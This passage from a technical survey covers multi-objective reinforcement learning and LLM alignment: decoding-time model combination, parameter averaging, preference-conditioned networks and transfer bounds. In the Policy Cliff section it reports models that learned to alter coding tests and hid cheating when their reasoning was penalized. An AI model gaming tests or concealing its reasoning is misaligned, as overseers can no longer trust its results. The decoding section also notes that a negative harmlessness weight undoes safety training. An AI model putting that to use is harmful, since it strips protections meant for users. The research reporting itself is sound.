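Suppose two responses have rewards (1,0) and (0,1), the reference policy is uniform, and β = 0.5. If the true weight is x = 0.5, the best policy gives each response probability 0.5.

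| Weight used | Probability of the first response | Exact cost | Limit D²/(8β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.0098 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.037 | 0.04 |

With a penalty, doubling the error in the weights multiplies the loss by almost four, whereas the worst loss without a penalty grows in proportion to the error.

The advantage disappears when β is very small. The penalty doesn't depend on the weights, so the central inequality for reused policies still holds and limits the loss to D. This limit is lower than D²/(8β) once D exceeds 8β. With β = 0.001, that happens when the weighted rewards of two responses change by more than 0.008 relative to each other.

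The formula measures the loss in the penalized objective, not in reward alone. If the true weight is 0.6, the correct policy earns an average reward of 0.52, while the policy for 0.7 earns 0.54. The policy for 0.7 is worse only because it is further from the reference policy. A test that records rewards but not the KL divergence would rank it higher.

### Combining models at decoding time

The formula for π_w also shows how to serve every weight vector from a few trained models. Let π_i be the optimal policy for reward i alone, with the same reference and the same β. If the weights sum to 1, multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, gives

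π_w(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ π₂(y)^w₂ …

In the two-response example, each single-reward model assigns probability 0.88 to the response its reward favors. At x = 0.6, the product assigns the first response probability 0.60, which is optimal. Covering all weights takes only one training run per objective, far fewer runs than the grid of training weights described earlier requires.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this needs the penalty. Suppose responses 1 and 2 have rewards (1,−1) and (−1,1), and responses 3 and 4 have rewards (½,½) and (0,0), in an unknown order. Without a penalty, the two single-reward models always give responses 1 and 2 respectively, so they can't be used to tell which of 3 and 4 is the better compromise. With a uniform reference and β = 0.5, each model gives the better compromise e ≈ 2.7 times the probability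 of the other, and the product keeps that ratio.

Multi-objective decoding applies the product rule to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each possible next token, it multiplies each model's log-probability by that model's weight and adds the results, then picks the token with the highest total. The models must divide text into the same tokens, and all of them must run for every token.

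Shi and colleagues tuned LLaMA2-7B models, each for a single reward, then compared their method with averaging the models' parameters and with retraining for each weighting. On a summarization task with 11 weightings, their method generally gave the best trade-offs. On an assistant task with three equally weighted rewards, its reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging, but retraining balanced harmlessness and humour better. These comparisons use only reward. Shi and colleagues note that they could not directly measure how far their method moves from the reference model, so part of its advantage could come from moving further from that model than the alternatives do.

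They also combined three models that differed in size and training, so the formula no longer strictly applied. One weighting scored higher than the coding model on all four tests. In mathematics it scored 44, compared with 33 for the coding model and 49.5 for another of the three models. The weights can be negative as long as they sum to 1. Giving the harmlessness model a weight of −1 and the helpfulness model a weight of 2 made the responses more harmful, so anyone with access to both models can reverse the safety training without any further training.

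If the models have different penalties, the product rule optimizes for the wrong weights. With β = 0.25 for model 1 and 0.5 for model 2, equal powers correspond to x = 2/3. Responses that consistently favour one objective at equal weights are a sign of this mismatch.

Imperfect training also adds a loss. If each model's log-probability for every response is within L of the optimal one, Shi and colleagues show that the loss is at most 2exp(C)L, where C is an upper bound on the models' KL divergence from the reference. For small L, the exact formula gives a smaller upper bound, βL²/2, because an error of L in a log-probability acts like an error of βL in a reward. But L measures the error over a whole response, so an error of 0.01 per token can add up to 2 over 200 tokens.

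### Why one token at a time is not exact

The product rule is exact for whole responses, but nobody can score every possible response. Applying it token by token can give very inaccurate results when the models predict the same next token but different continuations after it.

Suppose responses have two tokens, the reference is uniform and β = 0.1. If the first token is A, the second token determines whether the rewards are (1,0) or (0,1). If the first is B, the rewards are (0.6, 0.6) whatever the second token is. At x = 0.5, responses that begin with A have a weighted reward of 0.5 and those that begin with B have 0.6, so the optimal policy begins with A only 27% of the time. But each single-reward model begins with A 96% of the time, because it can then get nearly the full reward on its own objective. Combining the two models' probabilities for the first token also gives 96%.

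Hunt and colleagues derived an exact correction for this error for entropy-regularized policies. Averaging the action values of two optimal policies assumes that both can achieve their best returns at once, so the average is too high whenever the policies later disagree. The correction subtracts a measure of that disagreement. In the example, it lowers the value of A from 0.93 to 0.5. But it has to be learned for every weighting, which becomes much harder with more than two rewards.

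They also extended generalised policy improvement (GPI) to entropy-regularized policies, with the same guarantee as before. In the example, GPI makes the opposite mistake, undervaluing A and starting with it only 16% of the time. In their experiments, which included simulated control tasks with continuous actions, the corrected method matched or outperformed the alternatives on every task.

*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small value model for each objective to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. At each token, it multiplies the predictions by the user's weights, adds them up, and raises the probability of tokens with high totals. In experiments, including some with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it gave better trade-offs than fine-tuning a model for each objective and combining the models afterwards.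 Adding an objective requires only a new value model. However, the method still adds values computed as if each objective were pursued alone, so the criticism by Hunt and colleagues applies here too.

One check is to generate several complete responses, score them with the reward models, and compare the best one with the response from token-by-token decoding. If the best response often begins differently and scores much higher, the models probably disagree about how to continue.

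### Averaging the models' parameters

Running several models for every token takes a lot of compute. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the parameters of single-reward models that all start from the same pre-trained network. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than any one of them. The owner tries several averaging coefficients and keeps the ones that score best on sample prompts.

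The method assumes that, on every reward, the averaged model scores at least as high as the same average of the separate models' scores. It also assumes that the averaged models include an optimal one for every trade-off. Rame and colleagues prove that both assumptions hold approximately in a simplified setting with quadratic rewards. This setting is reasonable when training has not moved the parameters far apart.

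They tested this with LLaMA-7b models and two rewards for summaries, measuring the area between the achieved trade-offs and an ideal point, where lower is better. Averaging the models from two training runs did about as well as training models separately for many weightings. On news articles, the averaged models scored 0.367 and the separately trained models scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186.

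Parameter averaging is exact if the models differ only in a final linear layer, because it then averages their log-probabilities up to a constant. It is not guaranteed to be exact in general. Shi and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, sometimes no average of the parameters gives the optimal policy.

Averaging the parameters of two networks can fail even when the networks behave identically. Suppose a network computes the log-odds of the first response as the product of two parameters. The pairs (√2, √2) and (−√2, −√2) both give log-odds of 2, so both networks choose that response with probability 0.88. Their average is (0, 0), which chooses it with probability 0.5. Shi and colleagues point out that attention layers in language models allow the same kind of sign change. Training is unlikely to produce such mismatched pairs if the networks share a starting point. An equal average of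 the models is easy to test, and if its scores fall below the average of the separate models' scores, the first hypothesis has failed.

Later work has focused on these weaknesses. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the single-reward models differ greatly, the merged model can do poorly on every objective. *Merge and Guide* (2025) proposes training each model on a different mixture of the rewards, and finds that merging these models can come much closer to the optimum than merging single-reward models.

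*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab et al., 2026) found that using the preference weights themselves as the averaging coefficients lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility on a summarization task. The best coefficients also differed between prompts, for example between safe and risky ones. The exact product rule, by contrast, uses the same weights for every prompt, but the comparison is imperfect because that rule optimizes the penalized objective.

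Kong and colleagues trained small networks to choose the coefficients separately for each prompt and layer. Their method scored best on all three tasks among methods that adjust to preferences without retraining. The method's guarantees cover only prompts like those used in training. The result supports choosing the coefficients by testing, as Rame and colleagues originally proposed, instead of setting them equal to the preference weights.

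### The Policy Cliff paper

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu uses the earlier result on tied actions to explain abrupt failures of language models. When m actions tie and the policy chooses evenly among them, an arbitrarily small change in reward can move (m−1)/m of the probability, or 90% for ten tied tokens. Xu proves the same result for several reward models combined with state-dependent weights.

Most of the evidence reinterprets other researchers' experiments:

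- OpenAI's o3-mini models, trained on coding tasks with a grader that could not detect tampering, learned to alter the tests in nearly 80% of cases. In a related experiment, penalizing suspicious reasoning led a model to hide its cheating.
- Training Qwen2.5-7B to reason raised its accuracy in mathematics from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%.
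- Training on human feedback raised people's ratings of a model's answers by 9.4 points, while the answers' actual correctness fell by 1.8.

These cases show that models exploit incomplete rewards, which can happen without any discontinuity because a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward can do badly on the right one even if that policy changes smoothly with the reward. Xu acknowledges that the size of the reward change in the cheating experiment is unknown.

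Xu also ran a direct test with a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, trained on three reward models. Slightly changing the safety reward model produced large shifts on several safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. But the paper doesn't give the size of the reward change or report repeated runs, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the difference.

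The experiment also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. With any positive penalty, the optimal policy is continuous in the reward, so the theorem about jumps doesn't apply. But a penalty this small still allows very steep changes, because a shift of 0.001 in the reward difference between two responses multiplies their odds by e. The results could therefore reflect a steep slope, a jump between different outcomes of training, or noise. Training at several intermediate rewards, with several random seeds at each, would help distinguish these explanations. Xu says that the theory still lacks systematic empirical validation.

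### Utilities that reward balance

A strictly concave utility, under which each extra unit of an objective is worth less than the last, can also make the response smooth, without a bonus for randomness. The two-state example jumps because a weighted sum usually has its maximum at a corner of the polytope of value vectors. A strictly concave utility can have its maximum partway along an edge. Because the polytope is convex, this maximum is unique, so by Berge's theorem the best value vector changes continuously with the weights.

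Suppose the utility is x log v₁ + (1−x) log v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the expected totals on the two objectives. At x = 0.4, the best point lies on the edge between (0,10) and (10,5), where v₂ = 10 − v₁/2. Setting the derivative along the edge to zero gives 0.4/v₁ = 0.3/(10 − v₁/2), so v₁ = 8 and the best value vector is (8,6). A policy reaches it by taking b in state 1 and, in state 2, taking c with probability 0.8 and d with probability 0.2.

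| Weight x | Best vector for the weighted sum | Best vector for the logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0,10) | (4,8) |
| 0.4 | (10,5) | (8,6) |
| 0.6 | (15,0) | (10,5) |
| 0.8 | (15,0) | (12,3) |

Small errors in x cause little loss here too. At a true weight of 0.4, using 0.45 reduces utility by 0.005 and using 0.5 reduces it by 0.020, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. But the utility has to match what the user wants. For someone with linear preferences at x = 0.4, (8,6) is worth 6.8, while (b,c) is worth 7.

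A solver for ordinary MDPs cannot find this policy in one run. At (8,6), the utility rises twice as fast with objective 2 as with objective 1, which corresponds to linear weights of 1/3 and 2/3. These weights are the breakpoint where (b,c) and (b,d) tie, so a solver given them may return either policy, but nothing in the linear objective favors the right mixture. One remedy is to solve the MDP using the utility's rates of increase at the current policy as weights, mix a little of the resulting policy into the current one, and repeat with smaller and smaller shares. If the solver keeps alternating between two policies, that suggests the optimum is a mixture of them.

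The policy should randomize at each visit to state 2, because a single random choice at the start would leave one run in five with no reward on objective 1.

Kong and colleagues also evaluate models with the Tchebyshev utility, which measures the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable value on each objective. In the two-state example at x = 0.4, the point (8.57, 5.71) minimizes this largest shortfall. This utility can also select policies on non-convex parts of the Pareto front.

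Unlike a weighted sum, the logarithmic utility can favor a different policy when the zero point of an objective moves. Adding 1 to the reward on objective 1 at every step raises every policy's total on that objective by 10, which leaves the best policy for a weighted sum unchanged. With the logarithmic utility at x = 0.4, it changes the choice from the policy with original totals (8,6) to the one with original totals (2,9), because further gains on objective 1 now add less utility. Totals of zero or less have no finite logarithm, so the user has to decide what zero means for each objective before setting the weights.

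## Training one network for all weights

A library holds a separate policy for each training weight. The alternative is to train one neural network that takes the weight vector as an extra input, so that it can produce a policy for new weights without further training.

### How the weights enter the network

In the simplest design, the network receives the weights w alongside its description of the state. A policy network then outputs a probability π(a|s,w) for each action. A value network outputs a vector ψ(s,a,w) for each action, which estimates the successor features of the policy for w. A common training procedure repeats three steps:

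1. Draw w at random at the start of an episode, usually from all non-negative weights that sum to 1.
2. Follow the network's current policy for w and record the feature vector φ at every step.
3. Update the value network to predict the recorded totals, and adjust the policy network to favour actions with a high w·ψ.

Since φ does not depend on the weights, an algorithm that learns from stored experience can use the same step to train the network for many weight vectors.

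Sharing a network saves effort because optimal policies for similar weights often share much of their structure, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. Separate training runs would each have to learn that structure again. In the two-state example, action b is optimal in state 1 at every x below 1/2, so the action the network learns there at x = 0.1 is also right at x = 0.4.

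### The designs of 2018 and 2019

Abels, Roijers and colleagues proposed the conditioned network in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that must keep collecting reward while the weights change. A network trained only on the current weights loses its policies for earlier ones, while a network trained only on random earlier weights adapts slowly to new ones. They therefore trained the network on each stored step with both the current weights and a random earlier weight vector.

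Stored experience also soon consists mostly of behaviour suited to recent weights. To counter this, Abels and colleagues added a second store that keeps whole episodes and discards those whose total rewards are most similar to the others'.

They tested this in Minecart, a game in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel. The agent sees only images. The weight space has seven optimality regions. The table shows the average regret per episode when the weights changed abruptly every 50,000 steps.

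| Method | Ordinary store | With the diverse store |
|---|---|---|
| No weight input, current weights only | 0.324 | 0.285 |
| Weight input, current weights only | 0.347 | 0.210 |
| Weight input, random earlier weights only | 0.288 | 0.220 |
| Weight input, both | 0.253 | 0.180 |
| A separate network for each stored policy | 0.255 | 0.191 |

With the diverse store, separate networks did about as well as the conditioned network by the end of training (0.063 and 0.068), so sharing mainly sped up learning. When the weights drifted to a new target every ten episodes, the separate networks had much higher regret than the conditioned network (0.718 and 0.222). None of the separate networks had time to become accurate, and the method kept older policies whose values it overestimated.

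Predicting a vector, with one value per objective, also reduced regret. When the weights changed abruptly, a network that trained on randomly chosen earlier weights but predicted only the weighted total had a regret of 0.338, compared with 0.288 for the matching network that predicted a vector.

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan proposed envelope Q-learning in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019). An ordinary update for weights w uses the network's prediction for w at the next state. The envelope update also includes the predictions for other weight vectors z, and uses the action a′ and vector z with the highest w·ψ(s′,a′,z). Suppose that in the two-state example the network has learned (b,c) at x = 0.45 but still returns (b,d) at x = 0.4. At 0.4, (b,c) is worth 7 and (b,d) only 6, so the envelope update trains the network towards (b,c).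 The update applies GPI's comparison during training and, like GPI, can select overestimated values.

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) combined a conditioned network with GPI. It separates the weights z that determine the policy from the weights w used to evaluate it. *UneVEn* (2020), which applies the idea to teams of agents, writes the value of the policy for z at weights w as w·ψ(s,a,z). To act at w, the agent chooses a set C of weight vectors and applies GPI to their policies. If C contains only w, the agent follows the network's policy for w. According to *State2vec* (2019), using only w gives the most accurate value estimates, while a wider set generalises better across tasks.

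The GPI bound carries over to such a network. Suppose that for every z in C, the predicted successor features are within a distance e of those of an optimal policy for z. Each action value at w is then wrong by at most ‖w‖e, which gives

loss ≤ 2(φ_max min ‖w − z‖ + ‖w‖e)/(1−γ),

where the minimum is over z in C. Including w in C removes the distance term, so only the network's error remains. In the two-state example at x = 0.4, an error of e = 0.1, about 1% of the length of the value vector of (b,c), gives a bound of 1.44. The true loss is zero if C contains only w, because each action value is wrong by at most 0.072 and the best action leads by 0.2 in both states.

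Newer algorithms have replaced all three designs but still take the weights as input. A comparison published in May 2026 includes none of the three. It tests algorithms from 2022 to 2025, several of which train a policy network alongside the value network instead of deriving the policy from the values. Universal successor features are still used in research on agents that must handle new rewards without further training, including *Robust Successor Features* (2026). *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises their dependence on features fixed in advance, because a network may not be able to predict the discounted totals of those features accurately. It also describes a method that learns the features and their totals together.

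### Fitting a policy that jumps

Standard networks are continuous functions of their inputs, but the optimal policy jumps at every breakpoint. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) gives a simple example in which an agent on a grid receives a reward of cx, where x here is the agent's horizontal position. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so the best direction flips at c = 0. The paper reports that in practice, optimal policies tend to vary continuously with the task over long stretches, with few jumps.

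A continuous network has to pass through intermediate policies near the jump, so its errors are concentrated there. If the network outputs probabilities, these errors usually cause little loss. Suppose that in the two-state example, the probability of action a rises steadily from 0 at x = 0.45 to 1 at x = 0.55, instead of jumping at x = 0.5. The two actions are almost equally good in this range, so the loss is at most 0.06, which occurs at x = 0.475 and 0.525. Halving the width of the transition halves this maximum.

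The errors can cause a large loss if the network outputs a single continuous action, such as a steering angle. Suppose a car must pass an obstacle, and passing on the left earns (1,0), passing on the right earns (0,1) and hitting it earns nothing. At x = 0.5, passing on either side is worth 0.5. If the steering angle varies continuously with the weight, and the car steers left at one end of the weight range and right at the other, it must steer straight into the obstacle at some weight in between. Collisions near a breakpoint, with clean passes at weights above and below it, are a sign of this failure. A policy that outputs probabilities over several distinct manoeuvres avoids it.

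The value network also has to fit jumps, because the successor features change abruptly when the optimal policy changes. Ingebrand and colleagues recommend training the network to predict a vector Q(s,a,c) and multiplying it by the weights c. While the optimal policy stays the same, the vector can stay constant, and the product still changes linearly with c, exactly as the true value does. The network then has to represent only the jumps.

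### A single policy with a continuity guarantee

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid the jumps by giving the weights a different meaning. They replace the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Tchebycheff utility,

u = −τ log Σ exp(w_k(I_k − v_k)/τ),

where v_k is the expected total on objective k and I_k is an upper limit on that total. When τ is small, maximising u amounts to minimising the largest weighted shortfall.

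For finite MDPs and positive weights, they prove that exactly one value vector is best for each w and that it is Pareto-efficient. Every Pareto-efficient vector is also best for some w. If no weight is below a minimum δ, the best vector moves at most L times as far as the weights do. Their formula for L can give enormous values, such as about 14 billion for the two-state example with τ = 1, δ = 0.1 and upper limits of 16 and 11, although no two value vectors in that example are more than about 18 apart. The theorem therefore rules out jumps in the best vector but gives little information about how steeply it can change.

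As with the logarithmic utility, this continuity reduces the value that a user with linear preferences gets. With upper limits of 15 and 10 and very little smoothing, the best vector at x = 0.75 is (12.5, 2.5), which is worth 10 to that user, while (a,c) is worth 11.25.

To find the best policy, Kubo and colleagues repeat three steps for each w:

1. Evaluate the current policy and compute how fast u rises with each objective. These rates serve as temporary linear weights.
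2. Compute action values Q for the temporary weights, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy.
3. Multiply each action's current probability by exp(Q/α), where α sets the strength of the penalty, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

After k rounds, the utility is below its maximum by at most a constant divided by k.

They also prove that the policy is continuous in w after any finite number of rounds, if the computation is exact and the initial policy is continuous and gives every action a positive probability. The proof is by induction on the rounds. If the current policy is continuous in w, its value vector and the temporary weights are too. The action values are also continuous, because they solve a Bellman equation, and a small change in that equation moves its solution by at most 1/(1−γ) times as much. The new probabilities are ratios of continuous functions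 with positive denominators, so the new policy is continuous.

This result also covers ordinary linear weights, where the limiting policy jumps. In the two-state example with α = 1 and a uniform initial policy, the odds of a against b in state 1 after k rounds are exp(k(2x − 1)). At x = 0.51, the probability of a is 0.55 after 10 rounds, 0.88 after 100 and almost 1 after 1,000. At x = 0.49, it falls towards 0. The policy is continuous in x after every round, but it changes more and more steeply around x = 0.5, without limit. Kubo and colleagues leave the continuity of the limiting policy to future work.

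They then built a neural-network version, called CMDPI, and a simpler variant, PCSAC, which uses the same utility but rewards randomness instead of penalizing movement away from the previous policy. They trained six methods on eight tasks with discrete actions, for two million steps and with eight random seeds. The table gives average ranks on two measures, explained below, where lower is better.

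| Method | Rank on hypervolume | Rank on expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| PCSAC | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo (2025) | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| CAPQL (2023) | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| C-MORL (2025) | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 |

CMDPI clearly leads on hypervolume, but the 95% intervals for expected utility overlap for all six methods. On eight simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, Kubo and colleagues tested only PCSAC, because the full update is hard to run stably there. It tied with COLA, a recent competitor, for the best hypervolume rank among methods that do not learn a model of the environment, and came first among those that do. These results do not test the continuity theorem, which applies only to the exact tabular form of the other algorithm.

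### Why a high hypervolume can hide a network that ignores the weights

Hypervolume is the size of the region that lies below at least one of the value vectors a method produces and above a chosen reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. It does not depend on which weights produced which vector.

In the two-state example, take (−1,−1) as the reference point and compare four networks.

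| Network | Hypervolume | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always (b,c), whatever the weights | 66 | 5 |
| (b,d) below x = 0.4 and (a,c) above | 26 | 1 |
| The optimal policy at every x | 76 | 0 |
| The optimal policy for 1−x instead of x | 76 | 15 |

The first network ignores the weights but scores far higher than the second, which responds to them and never loses more than 1. The fourth has a perfect score even though it does the opposite of what the user asks. Vectors in the middle add more to hypervolume because each one covers a large area.

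Expected utility has a similar weakness. For each weight vector, it takes the best value achieved by any of the policies found and then averages over the weights, as if someone always picked the right policy afterwards. The fourth network therefore gets a perfect score on this measure too.

On Minecart, Kubo and colleagues found that CMDPI had a higher hypervolume than PreCo (65 compared with 17.5) but a lower expected utility (−4.1 compared with −0.7), so the two metrics can rank methods in opposite orders. Neither measures whether the policy for a given w suits that w.

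### Measuring controllability

De las Heras Molins and colleagues call a network controllable if changing the weights changes its behaviour as intended. They run the network at many weight vectors and, for each objective, compute Spearman's rank correlation between the objective's weight and the network's total reward on that objective. The correlation is 1 if the two always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

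They tested it on three games:

- In Tetris, the agent earns rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them.
- In Snake, 256 snakes share a grid and earn rewards for eating food or the remains of other snakes, with a penalty for collisions.
- In a simplified online battle game, teams of five gain experience and destroy towers, with a penalty for dying.

For each game, they trained 30 agents with a weight input, using a multi-objective form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. They also trained 30 agents with the same method but no weight input, and 30 with ordinary PPO on a single reward. They then ran the best agent of each kind at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

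| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary PPO | Hypervolume, no weight input | Hypervolume, weight input | Rank correlations, weight input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | survival 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 | food −0.16, remains −0.66, survival 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 | lines 0.87, drops 0.73, rotation 0.70 |

Ordinary PPO had the highest hypervolume and expected utility in two of the three games, although its agents cannot respond to weights. The correlations show that the Tetris agent responds to all three weights, while the weight on towers in the battle game has almost no effect. In a separate Tetris run, the researchers put all the weight on rotation halfway through a game, and after a short delay the agent rotated pieces much more often.

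With three objectives, a negative correlation does not prove that a policy is bad. Suppose two policies have value vectors (0,2,10) and (10,1,0). The first is optimal at weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the second at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The weight on objective 2 has risen, but the optimal total on it has fallen from 2 to 1 because the other weights also changed. This effect may partly explain the figure for remains in Snake, where eating remains earns only 0.01 and a collision carries a penalty of 1. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward design.

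A high correlation does not prove that the policy is good, either. In the two-state example, the optimal policies at the ten weights x = 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 have a rank correlation of 0.92 on each objective. A network that switches policies at x = 0.5 and 0.7, instead of 1/3 and 1/2, has the same correlation but loses up to 1.75.

### Testing every policy at every weight

Comparing the network's policies with one another at each weight reveals this kind of error:

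1. Choose a fine set of weight vectors, including the extremes.
2. For each vector z in the set, run the policy conditioned on z for many episodes and average the discounted features to estimate its value vector ψ_z.
3. Compute w·ψ_z for every pair of conditioning weight z and evaluation weight w.
4. For each w, subtract w·ψ_w from the highest w·ψ_z. If the difference is larger than sampling error can explain, the network has a better policy for w than the one it uses there.

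With 100 weight vectors, there are 10,000 pairs of a policy and a weight vector to evaluate, but this takes only 100 sets of runs, one for each policy. A policy's value under any weights is the inner product of those weights and the policy's value vector. The value vectors should come from actual runs, since the network's predictions may be wrong.

The test finds the following gaps for the network that switches at 0.5 and 0.7. At the other six weights, the network already uses its best policy.

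| Evaluation weight x | Value of its own policy | Best value found | Conditioning weight that gives it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 6.50 | 6.75 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 5.50 | 7.25 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
| 0.55 | 7.75 | 8.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 8.25 | 9.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The better policy always comes from a higher conditioning weight, which suggests the network switches too late. Small gaps on both sides of a breakpoint suggest a blurred jump, and large gaps at the extremes suggest the network has mixed up the objectives. As with GPI, taking a maximum favours overestimates, so some gaps will appear by chance. Rerunning both the policy that appeared best and the policy for w on new episodes corrects for this.

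Until the network is retrained, users can look up the best conditioning weight for each w in a table and give the network that weight instead of w. In the example, this removes all of the loss at the ten tested weights.

The gap is only a lower limit on the loss, because the test compares the network with itself. A network that ignores the weights returns the same policy for every z, so it has no gaps. Equal values for every z at a given w are a sign of this problem. A network can also choose the best of its own policies for each weight and still lack a better one. Training an ordinary policy from scratch at a few weights, especially the extremes and the points where the network switches policies, can reveal both problems. In the two-state example, such a policy would earn 15 at x = 1, while a network that always returns (b,c) earns 10.

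## Reusing policies when the dynamics differ

So far, each stored policy has run under the same transition probabilities as in training. In practice these also change, for example when a robot's joints wear out or a road on a delivery route closes. The rewards may still be known exactly, but the stored value vectors were computed with the old transition probabilities.

### What stops working

Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under a policy π. The policy's successor features, from every state, are

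ψ^π = φ + γPφ + γ²P²φ + …

The value is linear in the weights, which multiply this whole sum, but not in the transition probabilities, which appear within the sum raised to higher and higher powers.

Suppose that action a in the two-state example leaves the process in state 1 with probability y, instead of always moving it to state 2. At x = 0.6, the policy (a,c), which is optimal when y = 0, is worth 9 at y = 0, 8.07 at y = 0.5 and 6.3 at y = 1. Its value is not linear in y, since a straight line between the endpoints would give 7.65 at y = 0.5. The policy (b,c) never takes action a, so it is worth 8 at every y and becomes optimal once y passes 0.53. The breakpoint between the two policies also moves, from x = 1/2 at y = 0 to 0.59 at y = 0.5 and 0.91 at y = 1.

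Several earlier methods depend on linearity and fail when the dynamics differ. Suppose a prize worth 10, after discounting, can be reached only by passing through two doors. The first opens with probability y and the second with probability 1−y, so trying for the prize is worth 10y(1−y). A safe alternative is worth 1. The safe policy is optimal at y = 0 and at y = 1, but at y = 0.5 trying for the prize is worth 2.5. A policy can therefore be optimal in two environments and not in a mixture of them. Interpolating between the optimal values at y = 0 and y = 1 would also give an upper limit of 1 at y = 0.5, which is below the true optimal value of 2.5.

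An owner who knows the new probabilities can solve the equations for ψ^π again, and all the earlier sections then apply. The problem is harder when the owner knows only that the new environment is close to the old one.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, from Kearns and Singh's work on efficient exploration, limits how much the value of one policy can differ between two environments. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. Across all states and actions, let ε_R be the largest difference in reward between the two environments, and let ε_T be the largest difference between their next-state distributions, measured as the sum of absolute differences over all next states.

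Write V and V̂ for the policy's values in the two environments, and Δ for the largest difference between them at any state. The immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R. The expected values of the next state differ by

P·V − P̂·V̂ = (P − P̂)·V + P̂·(V − V̂).

The last part is an average of value differences, so it is at most Δ. In the other part, the entries of P − P̂ sum to zero, so we can subtract any constant from V without changing the product. V lies between 0 and R/(1−γ). Subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than R/(2(1−γ)), and the product is at most ε_T R/(2(1−γ)). Therefore

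Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T R/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T R/(2(1−γ)²).

The transition term has a second factor of 1/(1−γ) because a wrong transition can happen at every step, and each one can affect all later rewards.

This limit holds for every policy, so the optimal value cannot change by more than this either. As with changed weights, the loss from reuse is at most the change in the optimal value plus the change in the stored policy's value:

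loss ≤ 2ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T R/(1−γ)².

With identical dynamics, this is the familiar bound 2δ/(1−γ).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma overcounts transition errors. Its recursion lets a fraction ε_T/2 of the probability go astray at every step without limit, and the total soon exceeds 1. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, which leads to

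Δ ≤ R/(1−γ) − (R − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

No smaller bound is possible from the same information. The paper's example has a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever in one environment. In the other, the state gives a reward of 1 − ε_R and moves to a state with value 0 with probability ε_T/2 at each step.

The table compares the two versions, doubled to bound the loss from reuse, for R = 1 and equal rewards.

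| γ | ε_T | Original bound | Tight bound | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.65 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 198 | 99.5 | 100 |

Even the tight version is informative only when ε_T is below 2(1−γ)/γ, which is 0.22 for γ = 0.9 and 0.02 for γ = 0.99.

### Policies computed from estimated probabilities

The same question arises when someone estimates the transition probabilities from data, computes an optimal policy and stores it as a lookup table. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, bound the loss by working backwards from the last step. With k = ε_T/2, their result for an infinite horizon is

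loss ≤ 2Rγk/((1−γ)(1 − γ(1−k))).

This equals twice Lobel and Parr's bound when the rewards agree, although the proofs are quite different.

For a problem with T stages and no discounting, their bound is (2R/k)(k(T+1) − 1 + (1−k)^(T+1)). With T = 10 and k = 0.05, the bound is 4.75R, while the largest possible total reward is 11R. For small k, the bound is close to kRT(T+1), so doubling the number of stages roughly quadruples it.

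Mastin and Jaillet give an example showing that the factor of 2 cannot be avoided for undiscounted problems with T no larger than (1−k)/k. The only decision in the example is between two paths. At every stage, path A has a probability k of reaching a jackpot, but the estimates assign that probability to a worthless exit. On path B the errors are reversed. Both paths appear to be worth half of what A is really worth, and a tiny extra reward tips the choice to B, which is really worth almost nothing. The estimates undervalue A and overvalue B by the same amount, so the loss is twice the error in either value. Mastin and Jaillet say that such cases are unlikely in practice.

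### A tighter bound from the old values

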